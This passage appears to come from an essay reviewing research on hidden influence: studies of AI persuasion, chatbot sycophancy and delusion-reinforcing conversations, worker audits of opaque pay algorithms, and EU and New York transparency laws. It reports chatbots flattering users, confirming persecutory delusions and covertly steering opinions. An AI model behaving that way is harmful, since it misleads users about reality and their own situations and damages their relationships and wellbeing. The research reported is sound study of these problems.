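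The readers get a false picture of what other people think. Kuran's theory concerns people who misjudge public opinion because others hide their views out of fear. If millions of people send out opinions that sound firmer than they are, the public could misjudge its own opinion even if nobody hides anything. Röttger and colleagues did not test this, and readers who know that a text came from AI might discount how firm it sounds.

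### Political arguments, open and hidden

Most research on persuasion by chatbots concerns politics, and most of it studies open argument. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

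Susser and colleagues worry most about systems that exploit information about each person. In these experiments, such information added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under a simple instruction to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

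*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI can produce highly persuasive arguments that aren't reliably true, then finding an argument convincing is no longer much evidence that it's right. A listener who knows this has a reason to trust all arguments less, including sound ones. That reason is an undercutting defeater of the kind Harris describes.

In ordinary use, however, people may rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the claims were hard for users to miss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler chatbot could change people's political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks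 to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot raised the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The estimate for the hidden arguments is 1 point, and the true figure could be zero.

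The main obstacle was finding an opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had come up with only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but even then only 60 per cent of the group heard about it. Assuming the arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the opinions of those who did shifted by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still very little, though they had seen only a few passing remarks.

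Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, and that a company seeking real influence would have to argue openly, which people are more likely to notice and resent. This is persuasive for subjects that users seldom raise, but less reassuring for those they do, as when Ines asks about her pay. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden remarks, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the two topics differ, but it suggests that the hidden remarks were limited less by secrecy than by how seldom users raised the subject.

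All these studies measured opinions about public questions. A person can change her mind about basic income without being mistaken about anything, and none of the results shows whether a chatbot could keep her from realising that she is underpaid. Opinions also don't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations led people to sign petitions, but that the strategies that changed the most opinions were not generally the ones that won the most signatures. The shopping and writing experiments are more relevant because participants had to judge a fact about their own situation, whether something was influencing them, and most got it wrong.

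*Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes how a chatbot might affect people's sense of grievance. Suppose a company, with good intentions, makes its assistant more soothing in political conversations. If its training had often treated anger about policing as abusive, the change could mute that anger more than anger about taxes. People angry about policing would then get less confirmation that their complaint was about something real, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the change. This is a thought experiment that so far has no measurements to support it.

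### Why most warnings fail

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people are less persuaded by a political message when a label says AI wrote it. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw that label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no reliable difference to the size of that shift.

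In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about economic questions on which each participant disagreed with most economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

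| What people were doing | What the warning told them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a book | The chatbot promotes the books marked "Sponsored" | No reliable reduction |
| Writing with suggestions | The suggestions are biased | No reduction |
| Editing an AI-written opinion | AI can make your views seem more extreme | No reliable change |
| Reading a political message | AI wrote it | No reliable reduction |
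| Discussing economics with ChatGPT | It leans towards the party you oppose | 28% less persuasion |

In the persuasion model, a careful receiver can correct for a message only if she knows the rule behind it. If she learns only that AI wrote the message, she still doesn't know which way it leans. She can learn that from the warning about party bias, but also from some of the warnings that failed, such as the one about sponsored books, so knowing the direction can't be enough. Perhaps people resist influence more readily when it comes from a political opponent than when it comes from a salesman or from a sentence they are in the middle of writing.

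The one warning that worked may not have left people better informed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the view most economists share, so the warning led participants to resist arguments that were probably sound. A company that wanted couriers to ignore an accurate answer about their pay could try telling them the chatbot was biased against people like them.

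## AI systems that confirm a mistaken picture

A chatbot can mislead Ines even if nobody is trying to steer her. Suppose she tells it that her pay is down, probably because of a slow week, and the chatbot agrees. It may agree simply because agreeable answers were rewarded during its training.

### How ratings reward agreement

People cannot rate every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers collect a sample of ratings and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with this model. People usually like true answers, but they can't always tell which ones are true.

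Suppose Ines's message includes her earnings and her number of deliveries, and 100 raters compare two replies to it. One reassures her that every courier has slow weeks. The other points out that she made as many deliveries as usual, so her average pay per delivery must have fallen, and suggests comparing offers with someone. Forty raters check the figures and prefer the correction. The other sixty don't check them, and prefer the reassurance because it is kinder. None of the raters wants to mislead her, but the preference model learns to score reassurance above correction.

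Suppose the chatbot writes several drafts, each equally likely to reassure or correct her, and sends the one with the highest score. It will reassure her whenever at least one draft does. The probability of this is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ for n drafts, or 75 per cent with two drafts and 94 per cent with four, although only 60 per cent of the raters preferred reassurance. Developers usually adjust the model instead of choosing among drafts, but this also favours reassurance.

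Real preference models reward many things besides agreement, so the effect may be much weaker. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite evidence that people's ratings can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a preference model for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to confirm a dubious claim or take over a personal decision, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The share of chosen answers that did either of these things hardly changed with the number of answers available. The preference model neither corrected the problem nor amplified it as happened in Ines's case.

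### One and a half million conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the problem in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is much narrower than "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity as a whole loses influence. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

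A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have the potential to disempower patients because they control prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their illnesses, but whether this does harm depends on how doctors use that control. The researchers counted actual harm only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted taking Claude's advice.

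To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 per cent. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. About 8 per cent of them had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

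Claude most often reinforced mistaken beliefs through sycophantic validation, and seldom had to invent anything. The next most common mechanism was false precision, or giving exact answers to questions that nobody can answer exactly, such as the percentage chance that an ex-partner will come back. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In one group of severe cases, users offered technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users typically followed each confirmation with a larger claim. Some of those who came to believe such things ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

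Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only briefly, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took months. People may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

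Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was above average even when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. A developer can therefore use thumbs-up ratings to detect advice that users regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, including Sharma, who ran all the analysis. The team published its instructions to the models, but outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same conversations. The figures are also less exact than they look, because the rating model was checked only for coming within one level of human raters on a four-level scale. It did so more than 95 per cent of the time, but it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they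 missed anyone who came to harm and never told Claude. Users of other chatbots may also differ.

### Flattery that passes for a fair hearing

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. When people on a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong in a dispute, the models still took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

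The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. After eight exchanges, those with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. There was no neutral chatbot, so some of these differences may come from the disapproving one making people doubt themselves.

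*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. The first included a control group that chatted only about cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. One-sided facts shifted attitudes most, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues similarly found that a warm or machine-like tone made no difference to how much people thought they were in the right. A developer who removed only the validation and warmth would probably leave most of the effect on beliefs.

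Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Some people in the experiments on personal conflicts likewise described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", but a 2025 preprint of that research reports no clear difference in how often people described the disapproving one that way. In a separate experiment, approval had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. Telling people that the adviser was an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence.

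People can recognise flattery when asked to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants using a purpose-built questionnaire rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. But in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices solve problems with both kinds of chatbot. When asked afterwards, most had not noticed any difference. Others notice the agreement but misread it. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) thought the chatbot had come to share his view of driverless cars because he was "making good points".

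Naveed and Fain's results are less alarming. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They also ran each version through standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. In another, the chatbot judged the same dispute twice, once from each side's account.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Right answer after pushback | Told both sides they were not at fault | People changed their opinion | People became less confident |
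|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 82% | 19% | 36% | 14% |
| None | 60% | 25% | 38% | 4% |
| Be mildly agreeable | 45% | 41% | 36% | 7% |
| Be strongly agreeable | 9% | 63% | 39% | 10% |

The four versions behaved very differently, but people changed their opinions about equally often with each. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect. None of the three questions has a correct answer, so the study can't show whether agreement keeps people from discovering a mistake.

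Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a puzzle with a correct answer. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the rule, but 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

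With ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent of people found the rule, and their confidence in their guesses rose by about 5 points out of 100 over three rounds. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. People given a chatbot instructed to provide only true examples that fitted their guesses did about as badly as those given ordinary GPT-5.1, so examples could mislead people even when they were true. With examples deliberately chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule. This was fewer than with random examples, and the improvement over confirming examples could be due to chance.

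Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a perfectly rational person would be misled in the same way if she assumed the examples were a fair sample. As in the persuasion model, her reasoning is sound but she is wrong about the rule that produces the messages. Ines would be misled this way if she asked the chatbot for signs of a slow week and took its list for an impartial survey of the possible causes.

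### Delusions that a chatbot reinforces

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) takes both cases from news reports. It also cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, along with reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

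These reports are weak evidence about causes. They cover only people whose troubles came to someone's attention, and some of them might have developed delusions without a chatbot. In Torres's case, the ketamine may have contributed. Sharma and colleagues' data do not depend on anyone reporting a case, and they show the same cycle, in which the user makes a claim, the chatbot confirms it, and the user makes a larger one. But clinicians cannot diagnose a user from a transcript alone or tell from it what the user believed beforehand. To isolate the chatbot's effect, they would need to know how patients were doing before they started using one and how similar people who did not use one fared.

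Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether flattery alone could lead someone to believe something false. Their simulated user reasons perfectly and starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the two claims, more often the one she currently thinks is more likely, and the chatbot answers with one of two facts. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true claim.

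If a chatbot chooses between two facts for each answer, and each fact independently has a 40 per cent chance of supporting the wrong view, an impartial chatbot that picks at random will give misleading answers 40 per cent of the time. A flattering chatbot also states only true facts, but it picks whichever one suits the user's latest remark. When she voices the false view, at least one of the two facts will support it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she thinks the chatbot picks at random, each answer shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5. Starting from even odds, she will be more than 99 per cent sure of the false view once misleading answers outnumber accurate ones by twelve.

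In the simulation, flattering chatbots that could invent facts did the most damage, and one that flattered in every round left half of the simulated users deluded. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be flattering them both helped, but neither removed the danger. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, but kept talking to them. The simulation shows that people need not be ill or foolish to end up deluded, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

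### Who may call a belief distorted

Anyone who says that a chatbot has distorted a person's view claims to know better than that person does. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to similar claims about people who form relationships with chatbots. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, many users protested. Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated the protests as a symptom of dependency rather than as testimony about what users had lost. They argue that an institution may overrule people's accounts of their own experience only if it starts by presuming them competent, explains its reasons and stays open to correction.

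Sharma and colleagues' study does not fully meet that standard, because a company's model decided which conversations risked distorting reality and the users had no chance to reply. How much this matters depends on what the belief is about.

People don't have to defer to an institution about facts that can be checked. Anyone can see whether a sequence of even numbers breaks the "goes up by two" rule, and other mathematicians could examine Brooks's discovery. But the model that rated the Claude conversations could not check what users said. A woman whose former partner was ringing her doorbell by remote control would sound much like someone with a delusion of persecution. A chatbot that doubted every such story would fail her as badly as one that confirmed every story would fail people with delusions. A chatbot could instead suggest a test, such as looking up which accounts can control the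 doorbell.

Other people's motives are harder to check. The user has an advantage over Anthropic because she has met the person, but the chatbot has heard only her side. It can't know enough to call her partner "clearly a narcissist", even if she turns out to be right. With no special instructions, the chatbot in Naveed and Fain's test cleared both parties to the same dispute of blame about a quarter of the time. Both may sometimes deserve it, but a verdict that either side can get by asking is poor evidence for either. One can criticise the chatbot's certainty without claiming to know what the partner was thinking.

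The objection is strongest about values, and Sharma and colleagues largely accept it. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that a chatbot that substitutes its own, even with good intentions, risks disempowering them. They also don't treat deference as a harm in itself. They use a person's own regret as evidence that she acted against her values, so she remains the judge, though people also regret sincere messages that were badly received. Some ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) credited its validation with real benefits to their mental health. An outsider is poorly placed to dispute this, but those benefits are not evidence that what the chatbot told them about other people was true.

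### What developers have changed

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public backlash against its flattery, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues mention. Finding out whether the next version is less sycophantic requires running the same test on both.

Naveed and Fain independently tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, and published their results in November 2026. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated opinions between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, whereas a chatbot that ignored those opinions would agree about 50 per cent of the time. This is one small model, and they did not test its predecessors, so the result shows that the problem persists but not whether it has shrunk. In Sharma and colleagues' data, signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and fell towards the end of the year, but nothing links the fall to any particular change in Claude.

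Naveed and Fain measured one remedy, the instruction to put accuracy first. It raised the share of right answers under pressure from 60 to 82 per cent and left general knowledge almost unchanged. But people rated that version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Its tone may explain these ratings, since the instruction changed how the chatbot spoke as well as how readily it agreed. If people dislike the disagreement itself, a company that trains its chatbot on their ratings will tend to undo the correction.

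## How people find out, and what laws require them to be told

Ines needs other couriers' records to judge her own pay, however honest her chatbot is. People can uncover hidden facts like these in several ways, but an operator can make each one fail.

| Method | What goes in | What it can reveal | How an operator can make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling records | Screenshots and pay statements from many people | Differences between people and changes over time | Remove past records from the app |
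| Matched accounts | Test accounts that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the result | Recognise the test accounts and treat them differently |
| Data donation | Recordings of what volunteers see | What real users are shown | Ban or block the recording software |
| Insider disclosure | Internal documents or testimony | Rules and motives that users could not infer | Let few employees see how the whole system works |
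| Legal requests | One person's request for her own data | What the company has recorded about her | Delay, or send files she can't interpret |

### The Shipt workers' screenshots

Shipt, a US grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 for each order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value. A worker who delivered $50 of groceries could calculate that Shipt owed her $8.75 before tips. In spring 2020 the company began testing a new formula, which it did not publish. Shipt said the formula took account of things like mileage and shopping time and would be fairer, but some workers reported earning less.

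Organisers asked workers for screenshots of their pay histories and copied each order into a spreadsheet by hand. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe working with these organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org to automate this work. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software extracted the figures. After sending at least ten orders, a worker could ask for her average pay and what she would have earned under the old pay rule. She could also see the average for her area if enough other workers there had signed up.

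For each order, the researchers calculated what the old rule would have paid and compared it with what the worker received. If the amounts differed, they concluded that the new formula had set the pay. Because they could compare both ways of paying for the same order, they didn't need to find two similar workers.

By October 2020, 201 workers had submitted 5,684 orders. After removing apparent errors and workers with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The new formula paid these workers an average of 57 cents more per order than the old rule would have. Yet about 41 per cent of them were earning less than they would have under the old rule, and half of those were earning at least 10 per cent less. The same people generally lost money week after week, so their losses were not just bad luck.

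Gizmodo reported that Shipt had said average base pay remained "consistent overall". That could be true while two in five workers took a pay cut, so a worker could not tell from the average whether her own pay had fallen.

The staggered rollout also made the change hard to spot. Shipt had moved some workers to the new formula by February, while others were still on the old rule in mid-October. Two workers who compared their pay in June might have been on different systems without knowing it.

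The study did not explain why some workers lost money. The researchers knew little about them except where they worked, and pay changes showed no pattern by state. The 140 workers were a tiny part of Shipt's workforce of about 200,000, and organisers had recruited them, so people with complaints were probably overrepresented. The 41 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole workforce. But the order-by-order comparison is good evidence that Shipt cut some workers' pay through the new formula without telling them.

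Another finding, that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage, is less certain because the calculation excludes tips and counts all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day, even if she took a break or worked for another app.

Ines and her colleagues could not copy this method, because her company has never published a rule. They would need to compare offers for the same delivery or for many similar ones. *FairFare* (2025) describes a more recent audit, also conducted without a published rule. A Colorado drivers' union and its research partners collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months to estimate what share of each fare the platforms kept. Organisers said the results helped them win a 2024 state law on what ride-hailing companies must disclose. Such projects still need technical help. When Calacci and Pentland published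 their study, no workers' group had used the Shipt tool without researchers.

### Tests, donated data and insiders

Pooled records can show that two people got different prices without showing why. A tester can look for the cause by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. In 2025 a reporter for a San Francisco news outlet changed a web browser's location while looking up hotel rooms in New York. The same rooms cost more when the browser appeared to be in San Francisco than when it appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. This is good evidence that location affected those prices, but it doesn't show much about how common the practice is.

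A company can defeat such tests by treating testers differently. Uber's Greyball tool picked out officials' accounts and showed them false maps. Test accounts can also miss personalisation that depends on a user's history. If Ines's app lowers its offers to couriers who have accepted low ones before, a new account will receive normal offers. The tester would have to accept low offers for weeks to see the effect.

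Data donation avoids this problem because real people record what they see on their own accounts. Researchers at New York University used a browser extension called Ad Observer to collect the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. In 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying they had collected data without authorisation and put users' privacy at risk. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and phone apps are harder to record than web pages.

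An insider can disclose something that nobody outside had thought to test. New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Passengers who compared fares would probably have blamed traffic or demand, since few would think to record their battery level. Researchers can then test the claim by comparing fares on two phones with different battery levels. They should do so because an insider may misunderstand the system or know only part of it, and Smalley notes that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

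### What one person can ask for

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Ines can ask her company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and it must normally reply within a month. She should get her own record of offers, and perhaps the company's estimate of the lowest fee she will accept. She won't get the other couriers' offers, because those are their personal data.

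When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects her, she also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the company. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain the result.

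The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling that a company must describe the procedure it actually used, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be a suitable explanation.

For Ines, such an explanation might read, "If you had refused more offers below €5 last month, we would have offered you €5.25 today." She would learn that the app sets prices individually and how she could raise her own, without learning anyone else's pay. But she would ask for an explanation only if she already suspected something. The company might also argue that a difference of €1.05 on one delivery does not significantly affect her, although over many deliveries it costs her a fifth of her pay.

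Companies must also tell people about such automated decisions without waiting to be asked. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing the drivers or having a human adequately review the decisions. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

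Those drivers had an obvious reason to complain because they could no longer work, yet they still waited at least four years for a penalty. A courier whose offers shrink slightly has no such clear sign that something has changed. Investigations that begin with complaints are therefore more likely to find harms that people can already see.

Access requests also return only what a company has chosen to record, which may not be what workers most need. In a 2021 court case that Calacci and Pentland describe, Uber said drivers might not get their full location histories because that could compromise passengers' privacy, though drivers could have recorded the same routes on their own phones.

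### New rights for couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), would entitle Ines to more information than the GDPR does. It requires companies to tell workers in writing about automated systems that affect their pay, including how those systems price individual jobs. Companies must disclose the main factors the systems use, the weight given to each, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. The directive also covers software that only supports a human decision, so a company can't avoid it by having a manager approve whatever the computer suggests.

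Ines could learn from this that accepting low offers leads to more of them, but she still would not see what anyone else earns. The directive also requires companies to give workers a private channel for contacting one another, which the company may not monitor. Couriers could use it to compare offers, so the channel may help them more than the written explanation does.

Some harms may still be too gradual to challenge. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who find that invitations from clients gradually stop coming. A suspended worker can ask the company for its reasons, but a worker whose search ranking has slipped may not know that a decision was made.

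Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Workers generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country without a national law, Ines would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and whatever other protections exist there.

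The EU's Pay Transparency Directive comes closer to giving her the missing comparison. It lets employees ask for their own pay level and the average pay, broken down by sex, of people doing equivalent work. *Which EU countries fight pay gaps?* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) reports that most countries missed its June 2026 deadline too. The directive also covers only people in an employment relationship, and delivery companies often treat couriers as self-employed. The Platform Work Directive could also help with this, because if a platform controls people's work, it presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

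### Feeds, chatbots and prices

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. A user can switch to that version and see how her feed changes, much as participants in the Facebook study compared their feeds with everything their friends had posted, but she can't see what the platform shows anyone else.

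Researchers can find out more than users can. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks to society, and those platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. A platform can ask to change a request for internal data if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Even when researchers get the data, users learn only what the researchers choose to study and publish.

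The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that uses them to steer someone into a ruinous loan might be banned, but one that steers someone towards a particular novel probably would not be.

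Someone has to detect manipulation before a ban on it can be enforced, and the people best placed to complain may not know that anything has happened to them. The act separately requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. A user who knows this may still not know whether the operator has instructed the system to favour a product.

New York State's algorithmic pricing disclosure law, in force since November 2025, applies to prices rather than pay. When a business uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm, it must generally display this notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice does not identify which data the business used. Instacart's price tests would not have required a notice if they were random, as the evidence suggests.

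Lawmakers have begun to move from requiring notices to imposing bans. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to bar businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product, with exceptions for genuine discounts such as loyalty programmes. The state legislature had passed a similar bill in June, but as of 19 November Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The Business Council of New York State argued that the state bill would prevent some personal discounts, which the attorney general's office disputed. Enforcing any such ban will require evidence of how companies set their prices, so audits and insiders will still matter.

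### Whether notices help

People rarely read long notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses that would have let the network share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. The students may have felt safe because a university was running the study.

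New York's notice is one sentence long, so it should be easier to read than a privacy policy. But people may still overlook it, as many did with Tang and colleagues' advertising disclosure. Or they may see it and choose much as they would have without it, as with Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels.

Even a shopper who reads and understands the pricing notice can do little with it. Suppose a shop uses personal data to set everyone's prices, charging half its customers $4 for eggs and the other half $5, and shows them all the same notice. In the persuasion model, a message that a shopper is equally likely to see at either price should not change her estimate of which one she is getting. She might decide to shop elsewhere, but she can't learn from the notice whether that would save her money. If the notice appears beside almost every price, she may also stop paying attention to it, or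 start to distrust fair prices along with unfair ones.

People respond more clearly when they can compare their situation with other people's. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and more likely to say they would look for another job. The information had no such effect on those above the median. A notice that "salaries vary" would have been true for both groups, but employees could not have learned from it which group they were in.

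This was one employer with an unusually open pay system, and people who say they will look for a job may not find one. Still, the result suggests that a better disclosure would show Ines her own pay beside the average and the range for similar deliveries in her city. The law would have to define "similar". Otherwise the company could compare her only with other couriers who accept low offers, as in the invented panel with the €4.25 fee.

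### Reasons to keep some secrets

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. For example, a competitor could copy a pricing formula that took years to develop. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company must give disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not make a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This procedure protects legitimate secrets without letting the company decide the dispute itself, but it helps only people who are willing to pursue a dispute.

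Secrecy can also stop people from gaming a system. If Uber published the exact signs that make it suspect fraud, dishonest drivers could avoid them. But companies can stretch this argument. If Ines learns that refusing low offers will raise her pay and starts refusing them, her company may call that gaming the system, even though she is only bargaining, using a little of the information the company already has about her.

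Other people's privacy is a stronger reason for caution. If Ines and Omar are the only couriers in a group and the app shows her their average fee, she can double it and subtract her own to find his. The Shipt tool reduced this risk by giving an area's average only when at least ten other workers from that area had signed up. Larger groups protect people better but can hide differences within them. An independent auditor with access to every record could look for those differences without publishing anyone's pay.

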